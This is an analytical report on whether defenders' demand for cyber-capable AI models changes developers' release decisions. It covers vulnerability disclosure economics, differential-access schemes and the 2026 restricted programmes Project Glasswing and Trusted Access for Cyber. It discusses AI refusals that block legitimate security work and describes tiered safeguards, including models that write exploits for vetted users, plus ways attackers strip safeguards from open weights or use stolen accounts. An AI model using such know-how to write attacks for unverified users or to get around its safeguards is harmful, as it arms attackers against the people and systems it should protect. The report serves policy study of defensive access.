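# Does Demand for Defensive AI Change What Developers Release? The Case of Cyber Capabilities

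## The question, and how defensive demand could affect a release decision

A dual-use cyber capability is an ability of an AI model that is useful for both defence and attack, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing the code that exploits it. Companies, governments and volunteer programmers want models with this ability for repairing their own software, while criminals and foreign intelligence services want them for breaking into it. In April 2026 Anthropic, a US AI developer, gave one such model only to a selected group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Its rival OpenAI also runs a restricted programme.

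The question is whether defenders' demand for these models changes what developers release, when, to whom and in what form. Money from banks and software firms might tempt a developer to sell a dangerous model sooner than it otherwise would. But the same customers might pay more for a model that few others have, which would give the developer a financial reason to limit access.

### From a flaw to a fix

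A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in a widely used database engine. This kind of error can let an outsider take control of the computer. An exploit is the working code or procedure that turns such a flaw into an attack. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

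*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker has less to do than a defender. Both must discover the flaw, but the attacker then only has to write an exploit and use it, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can often find the flaw by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. Landolt and colleagues report that this work used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a manual from the US standards agency NIST, warn that risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch may then be worse off than before it existed.

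Many people have not installed the patch. Souppaya and Scarfone give the common reasons: an organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch against its other software, or retrain staff, and makers of safety-critical equipment may require months of certification first. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, when the maker of a chip or driver has a fix but the companies that build products on it have not yet passed the fix on. Project Zero practises coordinated disclosure: it tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishes it only after a set time. The team allows 90 days for a fix, plus 30 days for users to install a fix that arrives before the deadline.

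Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports how long patching takes, using the annual study of data breaches by Verizon, a telecoms company. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those already exploited by attackers, down from 38%. The study covers incidents up to October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws in bulk, and the many new patches since then have probably not made organisations faster at applying them.

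The same model can help both defenders and attackers because the skills involved are general. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists code comprehension, tireless parallel search and tool use. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how the Glasswing model, Claude Mythos Preview, works through a program. It reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. The report gives a defender a starting point for a patch and proof that the flaw is real, but it also gives an attacker most of what an attack requires.

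AI systems can also write the patches. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, competing systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects on their own. One found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. A developer therefore probably cannot build a very good programming model without hacking skill, so deciding whether to release the model also means deciding whether to sell that skill.

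A better model helps least with installing patches. Landolt and colleagues represent a model by five rates: how fast its user discovers flaws, writes exploits, works backwards from a patch to an exploit, writes patches, and tests them. In their game, the speed at which the public installs patches is a separate number that a new model doesn't change. If both sides get the same model on the same day, it therefore speeds up every step of the attacker's work but only some of the defender's. This is the main argument for a head start, a period in which selected defenders have a capability that attackers lack.

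### What a developer can choose

A developer that has trained such a model has roughly five options:

- Withhold it, and use it only inside the company.
- Restricted access: offer the model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users.
- Staged access: give it to selected users first and to others later.
- General release: offer it to any customer, usually with safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that make the model refuse or block harmful requests.
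- Open weights: publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

Publishing a model's weights is the one step a developer cannot take back. A developer can cut off a customer who uses a model on its servers, but it cannot recall weights that someone has downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers who run an open-weight model offline escape all oversight. Skilled users can also remove the safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) still treats open weights with default safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions as separate policies, because safeguards that an expert can remove may deter a casual misuser.

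Developers also combine these options. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic offered the public a model named Fable 5, with protections that block some high-risk requests and pass them to a different model. It also offered users in its restricted programme an upgrade to Mythos 5, a model of the same class. Whether Anthropic "released" the capability that month therefore has no clear yes-or-no answer.

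*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends a sliding scale of access in which developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Promoting access widely also gives attackers the capability, managing access requires identity checks and technical controls that slow adoption, and denying access by default gives up much of the defensive benefit. Even for the most dangerous capabilities, the guide recommends giving a few defenders access, because determined attackers may obtain a comparable capability by stealing the model, building their own, or using an open-weight model slightly behind the best.

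### How demand could change the choice

For this question, defensive demand changes a developer's incentives if the developer chooses differently than it would have without defensive customers. Nobody can observe that alternative choice. If a company restricts a model because its lawyers fear a disaster, and then sells access to forty banks, the banks have not changed the decision to restrict it. Even a small change in release plans counts, such as launching six weeks earlier or adding a tier for security professionals.

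The most obvious way defensive demand could affect a release decision is through revenue. Security teams pay for models, and a developer that needs income will lean towards a form of release that lets it sell to them. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described this pressure for models that can automate AI research. Labs lack expertise in most fields where such a model would be useful, so they have reason to sell to high-paying customers who have that expertise. One researcher at a frontier lab saw "vast incentives for them to trade with the rest of the world". The argument applies fairly well to security, and it favours earlier and wider release if there are many customers. If most of the revenue would come from a few dozen large firms, a developer could earn it just as easily through a restricted programme.

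Early patching takes longer to have an effect. Once selected defenders have found and fixed the worst flaws, a later general release does less harm, and the developer has less reason to put it off. This favours restricting access first and releasing generally later. It only works if the fixes reach users in time. Commey's condition is that defenders deploy them before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. With a median of 43 days to patch, a head start of a few weeks would leave many machines exposed. Landolt and colleagues also model delay as a cost to the lab.

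Developers can also cite defensive need in public to justify their release decisions. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that tiered access shuts out defenders who weren't selected but doesn't stop attackers from obtaining capable models. A company eager to sell widely can use that argument, while one that prefers a small programme can argue that limited release gives defenders a head start. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts dismissed the limited releases as marketing. Because defensive need can justify almost any decision except withholding a model entirely, it probably emboldens developers to do what they already wanted more often than it changes what they want.

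Competition for the same customers also pushes developers to release sooner. Fortune relayed a report that OpenAI was preparing a security-focused system for a small group of partners, days after Glasswing began. If a rival sells a comparable model, a developer has more reason to release its own, because holding back loses business and may prevent little harm, since attackers can try to get the capability from the rival. But rivals can copy a restricted programme as easily as a public launch, so competition favours early release more clearly than wide release.

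Security firms and AI developers can both benefit from keeping a model restricted. Axios observed that advantage in the security business used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models, and that AI companies help decide which defenders get that access. A security firm with a model its competitors lack loses that advantage when the model is generally released. Commey notes that controlled access gives the developer subscription revenue, users' dependence, data on how they use the model, and control over the platform on which others build. The developer gets these benefits whether or not the restriction protects anybody. The interviewed researchers described a related arrangement, in which a lab sells weaker versions and keeps its most advanced system for itself.

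Commey also sees the opposite error, in which developers release too openly. A developer can benefit from open release by gaining an ecosystem of users or undercutting a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

### The developer's payoff

Commey writes a private developer's payoff from a release policy as

U = π − χJ

Here π is the profit under that policy, J is the harm that follows from it, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of the harm that the developer itself bears. J adds up the expected harm H(t) at every future moment t, counting later harm for less:

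J = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) H(t) dt

where ρ is the discount rate. A developer with χ = 0 ignores harm to others, and one with χ = 1 feels all of it. Weak liability lowers χ; a reputation worth protecting presumably raises it. A planner acting for society would count the whole of the harm, the benefits to everyone, and any loss that nobody can undo, so the planner may rank the policies differently. Commey's formal results concern the planner's ranking. For the developer the formula is only a way of keeping accounts, but a useful one.

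Suppose, using invented numbers, that χ is 0.3, that general release earns 100 and causes harm of 200, and that restricted access earns 30 and causes harm of 20. Defensive demand might reduce the harm of general release to 120 through patching by early users, and it might raise the earnings from restricted access to 60 through sales to security customers.

| Case | General release | Restricted access | Developer's choice |
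| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither change | 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 40 | 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 24 | General release |
| Patching only | 100 − 0.3 × 120 = 64 | 24 | General release |
| Higher restricted earnings only | 40 | 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54 | Restricted access |
| Both changes | 64 | 54 | General release |

The extra restricted earnings by themselves change this developer's decision, while patching by itself strengthens the choice it would have made anyway. With both changes, the developer makes its original choice. An outsider who looked only at the decision would conclude that defensive customers had no influence, even though two large influences had nearly cancelled out.

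By contrast, a more cautious developer in the same market, with χ at 0.5, initially prefers restricted release by 20 to 0. Patching does change this developer's choice, to general release by 40 to 20. Higher earnings from restricted release only strengthen the initial preference, and with both changes the developer still prefers restriction, by 50 to 40.

A developer restricts when the profit it gives up is less than χ times the harm it avoids. Initially, it gives up 70 in profit and avoids 180 in harm by restricting, so it restricts once χ exceeds 70/180, or about 0.39. With both changes, the figures are 40 and 100, and the threshold is almost the same, at 0.40.

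The example leaves out time. Defenders can patch first only if they get the model first, and the developer loses sales to everyone else while it waits. At χ = 0.3, patching adds 24 to the score of general release, so waiting is not worth it if the developer loses more than 24 by it, net of what early users pay.

Each of the five routes changes at least one term in the formula. Revenue and exclusivity change π, under one policy or the other. Patching lowers J. A rival's launch cuts the profit from waiting and, if attackers can use the rival's model, narrows the difference in harm between releasing and restricting. A good public justification may lower χ if it spares the developer some of the blame for harm. The direction of the overall effect therefore depends on measurable quantities, though χ can only be inferred from a developer's behavior.

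### What would count as evidence

The first evidence to collect is the timing of each release. Commey recommends recording when the developer announced the model, when customers could use it on the developer's servers, when the weights became available, and when particular groups could use it. If access widens just after a rival's launch, while the promised patches are still unfinished, competition is the likelier explanation. If it widens once the patches are out, the patching route is more plausible. Dates alone cannot establish the cause, because safeguards improve over the same months and the developer may have been waiting for those.

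A developer's stated reasons are weak evidence, since every developer has an interest in sounding careful. They deserve more weight when the developer gives them in advance and in a form that could turn out false, such as a promise to release once named software has patches. Prices are harder to fake. A high price for restricted access suggests that exclusivity is profitable. Free access suggests that the developer is not seeking immediate income, although it may want users' data or their dependence on the product.

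Records of patching can help show whether a developer had good reason to wait. Using public vulnerability records, Mosk found that firms with early access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The comparison group was Chinese and Russian firms without access. The records showed when software makers had fixed a flaw, but not when users installed the fix, so part of J remains unknown. They also cannot establish that the benefit influenced the developer's decision.

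The best evidence comes from cases where revenue and caution conflict, because a restricted programme that earns well and also looks prudent fits either motive. When patches are late, a developer can turn away paying customers or start selling before the patches exist, and its choice shows how much revenue it will give up for caution.

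## Before 2026: vulnerability disclosure, early staged releases and the case for defenders first

Long before AI models could find software flaws, security researchers argued about who should hear of a flaw first. Someone who finds one can keep quiet, tell the software's maker, or tell everybody. Most researchers assumed that looking for flaws was worthwhile, because each one they found and reported left one fewer for criminals.

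### Is it worth finding flaws at all?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested that belief in 2004 and came away doubtful. Imagine a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there may be no cost at all, because nobody else may ever find the flaw. But if an attacker does find it, a small group will exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. Disclosure then follows anyway and costs C_pub as before. Where p_r is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only if

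p_r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, reporting reduces expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery is above 1/1.25, or 80%.

Rescorla tried to estimate that chance from a public database of flaws. If a program has a limited stock of flaws and people find them in random order, discoveries should slow as the stock shrinks. Four operating systems of the period, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, showed no statistically clear slowdown. The most generous reading of the full data gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with a stock so large that searching barely reduced it. In that case, rediscovery is rare and most reports do net harm.

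Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, reporting one today brings the damage forward. With future costs discounted at 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least about 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12%, the figure is 52%.

Rescorla chose assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as treating every rediscovery as an attacker's, which makes the negative result more striking. But the database was messy and covered only a few years, so the analysis could easily have missed a real decline. Tödtmann (2004), in a mailing-list reply also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, objected that Rescorla had pictured secret exploitation as a few people working by hand. An attacker who puts an unreported flaw into a self-spreading worm can do enormous damage before anyone discloses the flaw, which makes C_priv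 much larger.

Rescorla did not apply this doubt to automatic discovery, and AI models strengthen the case for reporting in one way and weaken it in another. Two people who run the same model over the same program are more likely to find the same flaw than two people who each read a different part of the code, so p_r goes up. But models also help attackers exploit a published flaw quickly. If that doubles C_pub in the example above, the chance of rediscovery needed to justify reporting rises from 80% to 89%.

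Software makers can avoid the dilemma by fixing a flaw without revealing it. Rescorla thought this might be possible for companies that keep their source code private, although attackers may still find the flaw by analyzing the update. A maker that checks its code before shipping it avoids C_pub altogether. Such pre-release checking is probably the clearest argument for giving software makers a capable model early.

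### The deadline, and what it depends on

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between silence and immediate publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public-interest body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that chooses when to release the patch. Without a deadline, the maker tends to patch later than would be best for society, since its customers bear much of the damage. A deadline gives the maker a reason to patch sooner, but if it is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists. The best policy therefore lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and the industry settled on 90 days.

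According to Landolt and colleagues, this works only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before somebody else finds it, and users can install the patch faster than attackers can turn it into an exploit.

Keeping a software flaw secret was fairly safe when few people had the skill to look for it, but it is no longer safe when anyone can pay to have an AI model search. Suppose that each outside group searching a program has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw within 90 days. If ten groups search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 18%. With a hundred groups, it is 87%. These numbers are invented, and groups using the same model would not be fully independent.

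The condition about installing patches was already in doubt before the models of 2026. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe a security researcher who had GPT-4 analyse the patches for a flaw in a widely used remote-login library and write an attack on unpatched machines. Murphy and Stone also report that one of them, while building a test of AI hacking skill, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious flaws in a matter of hours, working from the published descriptions and the history of code changes.

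A patch can also lead attackers to related flaws. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that had no patch. Murphy and Stone do not attribute those attacks to AI, but they expect models to make it routine to search for flaws this way.

AI also helps software makers draft and test patches. Faster patching and faster rediscovery of flaws are both reasons to shorten the disclosure deadline. But neither gets patches installed sooner, and if a shorter deadline leads to earlier publication, attackers can start exploiting the flaw earlier against anyone who is slow to install the patch.

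Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds users who weigh an update's protection against the trouble of installing it, and an attacker who weighs the effort of searching for flaws. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy for the attacker, because an attacker who finds it too hard leaves the software alone. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosure if enough users install the update. Landolt and colleagues conclude that timing the announcement of each flaw no longer protects defenders much, and they look to the timing of model releases instead.

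### GPT-2 and the limits of the analogy

OpenAI had already released a model in stages in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator, because it was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation rather than hacking. It announced the model in February and published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest came out in November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger models with a few research groups that were studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

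In August two computer science graduates released their own copy of the full-size model, so anyone determined to misuse GPT-2 had a substitute for the last part of the delay. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One would expect this whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, whether anyone has the resources to look for a countermeasure, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more, because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had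 borrowed conclusions from software security that might not hold for AI.

GPT-2 illustrates the warning. No patch can stop readers from believing a fabricated article, so it was never clear what defenders were supposed to finish in the 264 days of its staged release. A head start makes more sense for a model that finds software flaws, since each flaw it finds may have a fix. But fixing those flaws doesn't stop other people from finding more. Defenders can use a head start to fix the flaws that today's model can find in today's code, and they have to do so again for the next model.

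### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a guide for developers published in June 2025, applies the idea of defenders first to whole models. It defines differential access as shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Refusing dangerous requests can restrict attackers, but it doesn't give defenders access. The guide criticizes developers for basing access decisions on harmful uses without considering whether important defenders could use the same capability safely. This risks what it calls an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have a capability that defenders lack.

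This is plausible, but the guide supports it only with argument. It gives no count of legitimate requests that models refused, or of attacks that better-equipped defenders would have stopped. It also concedes that many defenders lack the money and expertise to use such tools even when available, and for them refusals are not the main problem.

The guide describes three approaches on a sliding scale. Promoting access suits capabilities that open-weight models already match, and can include publishing weights and offering discounts and early trials. Managing access means sorting users into tiers. Denying access by default is for models that would give minor criminals the abilities of a state, or that find and exploit flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure stops working. The few defenders who still get access might work under supervision or use a weaker tool derived from the model.

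To choose between them, a developer first tests the model and scores it on the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score counts, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer also has to allow for the extra tools and further training that customers might add, which can cheaply raise a model's abilities. The guide uses skill as a stand-in for risk because the real effect on attackers and defenders is hard to estimate. The stand-in is rough, because a score of 5 is much less alarming if a rival already sells a model with that score, and much more alarming if the affected software takes a year to patch.

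The developer next sets a goal specific enough to narrow the set of possible users. Thousands of users could help reduce flaws in open-source software, but if the goal is to catch flaws while code is being written, the relevant users are programmers and the platforms they work on. The developer then rates candidates on how much depends on them and on how well they could use and protect the model. Operating-system makers, cloud providers and large security firms rank high on both. Power companies matter just as much but often cannot adopt new tools, so they need help or a capable supplier. Independent researchers can use the tools quickly, but there are many of them and they are hard to vet.

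In the guide's sample tiers, the big software and security firms get a model with minimal safeguards that will automate even plainly malicious operations. Smaller security companies and vetted researchers can use a model to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. If a new model is much more dangerous, independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose access.

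The guide works through four schemes:

| Scheme | Who gets access | What they do with it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established suppliers serving the energy sector | Build defensive products, with early access and higher usage limits | Operators have few AI staff, old equipment and strict regulators |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Many vetted researchers and academics | Request exploits that the model refuses to write for others | Recognising such requests reliably; stolen accounts |
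| Rapid response force | A small group of major software and security firms | Find and fix flaws before software ships; detect intrusions | Firms must cooperate without exposing their secrets |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Almost nobody directly | The model's owner simulates a state's attack on clients and tells them what it found | Clients must open sensitive systems; the price may be too high |

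The guide also suggests that developers agree on a standard period of early access, for example 90 days in which major software makers use a new AI model to search their own systems. The 90-day figure comes from coordinated disclosure. In the model of Arora and colleagues, a software maker hurries to patch a flaw because the flaw will become public on a known date. A software maker with early access to an AI model has the same reason to hurry only if it believes that the general release will go ahead on day 90. If the developer extends the period whenever patches are late, it protects users in the short run, but software makers learn that they can miss the deadline.

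Developers may also hold back because they fear liability if an authorised researcher misuses the model. The guide therefore proposes that governments consider a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers who give vetted researchers access to a defined range of capabilities and keep suitable safeguards in place. It would also protect the researchers. The guide suggests separate antitrust protection for the rapid response force, drafted carefully to avoid entrenching the largest firms.

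In the previous section's payoff formula, a safe harbour lowers χ, the share of harm the developer bears, for managed access only. That makes managed access more attractive than either refusal or general release. It also weakens the developer's reason to vet people properly, so the legal conditions would have to require the vetting that fear of a lawsuit previously encouraged.

The guide argues that large technology firms have strong reasons to adopt these tools anyway, so the market will partly meet their needs. It also notes that security customers dislike having a developer read their prompts, which may reveal weaknesses in their networks or their clients' data. Competing developers therefore have a commercial reason to offer less monitoring, so demand from defenders can weaken safeguards even when the defenders have no bad intentions.

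### Organisations that patch slowly

Giving defenders a better model helps if they act on what it finds. Murphy and Stone argue that a large share of organisations will not act, or will act too late. They call these "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

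Equifax, the US credit agency, is the main example. In March 2017 it received a warning about a flaw in a component of its web applications. Its staff began patching at once but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and make a complete list of its systems. A model that kept track of the company's servers might have helped, but one that discovers unknown flaws would not have, because the flaw was already public and a free patch was available.

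Neglect of this kind may have made financial sense. Skilled attackers are scarce, and a criminal attacks when the expected takings exceed the cost. In an illustrative case, an attack on a firm has a 5% chance of yielding $20,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $3,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody bothers, and the firm gets away with poor security. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes a target although nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect attacks to become cheaper as AI takes over the labour, and expect more people to be able to launch them. Attackers will also be harder to identify without the habits and reused code that give human hackers away.

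Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. When neither side searches much, the defender has probably missed any flaw the attacker finds, but with enough searching the defender can find nearly all of them. Google may search enough to reach the stage where the defender gains, while a firm that invests almost nothing stays in the first stage as the attacker's effort increases.

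Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders write fixes, review new code, list their equipment and spot intruders. But writing fixes seldom causes the delay. Project Zero reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws it found within its deadline, including extensions. Slow organisations would benefit most from tools that list equipment and watch networks, but these are expensive to adapt to each company's systems. Such organisations usually increase their security spending only after an attack, when everyone else may be trying to hire the same experts.

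The guide to differential access partly anticipates this objection by directing access to the suppliers of weak organisations. This works well when the supplier can update the product directly, as with cloud services, but badly for industrial equipment. After Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, was discovered in 2014, owners of some devices waited weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. Fixing software flaws also cannot prevent every attack. Of five well-known attacks on infrastructure that the guide reviews, three involved no major software vulnerability, and the attackers instead used weak logins and badly separated networks.

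Murphy and Stone based their forecast on surveys and past cases, and had no measurements of AI-driven attacks on slow organisations. They also assume that attackers will have capable models with weak or broken safeguards. Restricted access can delay this as long as attackers have no good substitute, so a slow organisation may benefit from a restricted programme without using the model itself. Slow organisations are also unlikely to be customers. The firms asking developers for access are mostly well prepared, so a developer that listens to its security customers will hear little from the organisations that a wide release would expose most.

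Developers would keep training models with these capabilities even if every security team stopped buying AI tools. Murphy and Stone point out that developers already had a commercial reason to train models that read and write code well, and hacking skill comes with that. The maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool, was valued at $9 billion in May 2025. Security customers have more room to influence what happens after training, when the developer decides who gets the model and with which safeguards.

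## The first restricted programmes, February to May 2026

OpenAI opened the first of the two programmes, a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. It launched the pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it described as its most capable so far at cybersecurity. Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* describes an authorisation scheme for many vetted researchers, which OpenAI's programme resembles, and a rapid response force of a few large firms, which Anthropic's resembles.

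### Identity checks at OpenAI

OpenAI wanted the pilot to fix a problem with refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in "my code". That request could come from a programmer repairing her own software or a thief with a stolen copy. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to automatically flag suspicious activity. It admitted that these safeguards might interfere with honest security work while it adjusted them.

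Trusted Access removed some of this friction for people who proved who they were. Individuals verified their identity online by sending a photo of a government ID to a company called Persona, according to Willison (2026), an independent programmer and blogger. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) describes how companies' security teams applied through their OpenAI account representative. Researchers who needed a still more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only level. Everyone in the programme still had to follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

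OpenAI acted in February because it expected other developers to soon offer many models with similar skills, some of them open-weight. If attackers will soon have a substitute, refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. Ordinary customers could also use GPT-5.3-Codex with the usual safeguards, so OpenAI restricted only the version that refused less.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

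Anthropic restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos Preview. It first let its own staff use an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. It had never held such a review before. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports these tests, gives these abilities as the main reason for deciding against general release.

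Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April with eleven outside partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google competes directly with Anthropic in AI, so Anthropic was not simply keeping its best model away from rivals.

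Participants could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs from the outside, secure the devices on their networks, and carry out penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weak points. Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work, so a bank could use the model to search its payment software for flaws but not to write new features for its app. Anthropic covered much of the early use with credits.

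*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes concern about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks as one of Anthropic's primary motives for the restriction. The model could turn single flaws into building blocks for an attack and then join the blocks into a complete one. Until then, an attacker with a list of flaws had needed an expert for that work.

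Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model in its Opus line. It did not specify how reliable they had to be, and it did not make wider release depend on the partners finishing their patches, although patching was the purpose of the programme. A software maker in Glasswing therefore had no publication date to work towards, unlike one that receives a report from Project Zero. The only deadline Anthropic announced was its own commitment to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

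The decision was also voluntary. According to a footnote in the *System Card*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require, did not require the restriction. That makes the decision better evidence of what the company wanted. It also means that Anthropic could have dropped the restriction without breaking its own policy.

### A model trained for security work

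OpenAI expanded its programme on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower kind of material. OpenAI described this model as having additional cyber capabilities and fewer refusals.

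It named only one new ability, reverse engineering of compiled software, which lets a user look for malware or flaws in a program without its source code. Defenders need this constantly because they run a lot of software whose source code is private, and attackers want it for the same reason.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest were established technology or security companies. Five were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that many organisations have no security team on call on a Friday night. It offered grants of free use to smaller specialist firms, but most of the 17 were not the slow patchers that Murphy and Stone worry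 about. OpenAI also gave the model to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

GPT-5.5, the next general model, came out about a week after that. On 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. By then it had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to show how they differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines a request for a working exploit and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a Trusted Access user, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the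 live site and confirms on a test server that the attack works.

That last step may be legitimate, since companies hire people to attack their websites, but a web address doesn't show whether the user has the owner's permission. Safety at the top level therefore depends mostly on OpenAI vetting the right people and monitoring what they do. A stolen account at this level is also worth much more to a criminal than an ordinary one. OpenAI paired the model with stronger verification, and from 1 June it required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on extra protection against account theft.

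### How the two programmes compare

By May the programmes differed as follows.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the users | Anthropic selects organisations; open-source maintainers can apply | OpenAI reviews applications from individuals and organisations |
| How many | Eleven launch partners and over 40 others | A target of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a smaller group at the top level |
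| What users get | A model that nobody else can use, for security work only | Fewer refusals from a model on general release; fewest from the Cyber versions |
| Monitoring | Classifiers flag misuse but do not block it | Classifiers block less than usual, but still block such things as password theft and malware deployment |
| What would widen access | Better safeguards, on later models | Better verification of users, limits on approved uses, and monitoring |

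Accounts differ on the number of Glasswing users. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) put it at around 40, including the launch partners. Anthropic's original figures add up to just over 50, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, refers to "roughly 50 initial partners". Axios' figure probably covers only the users other than the launch partners.

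Comparing Glasswing's 50 organisations with OpenAI's thousands of users exaggerates the difference. Most people in Trusted Access got an ordinary model that refused less often, and a single Glasswing member may have hundreds of engineers using the model. The fairer comparison is with the users of GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI did not say in its announcements how many there were.

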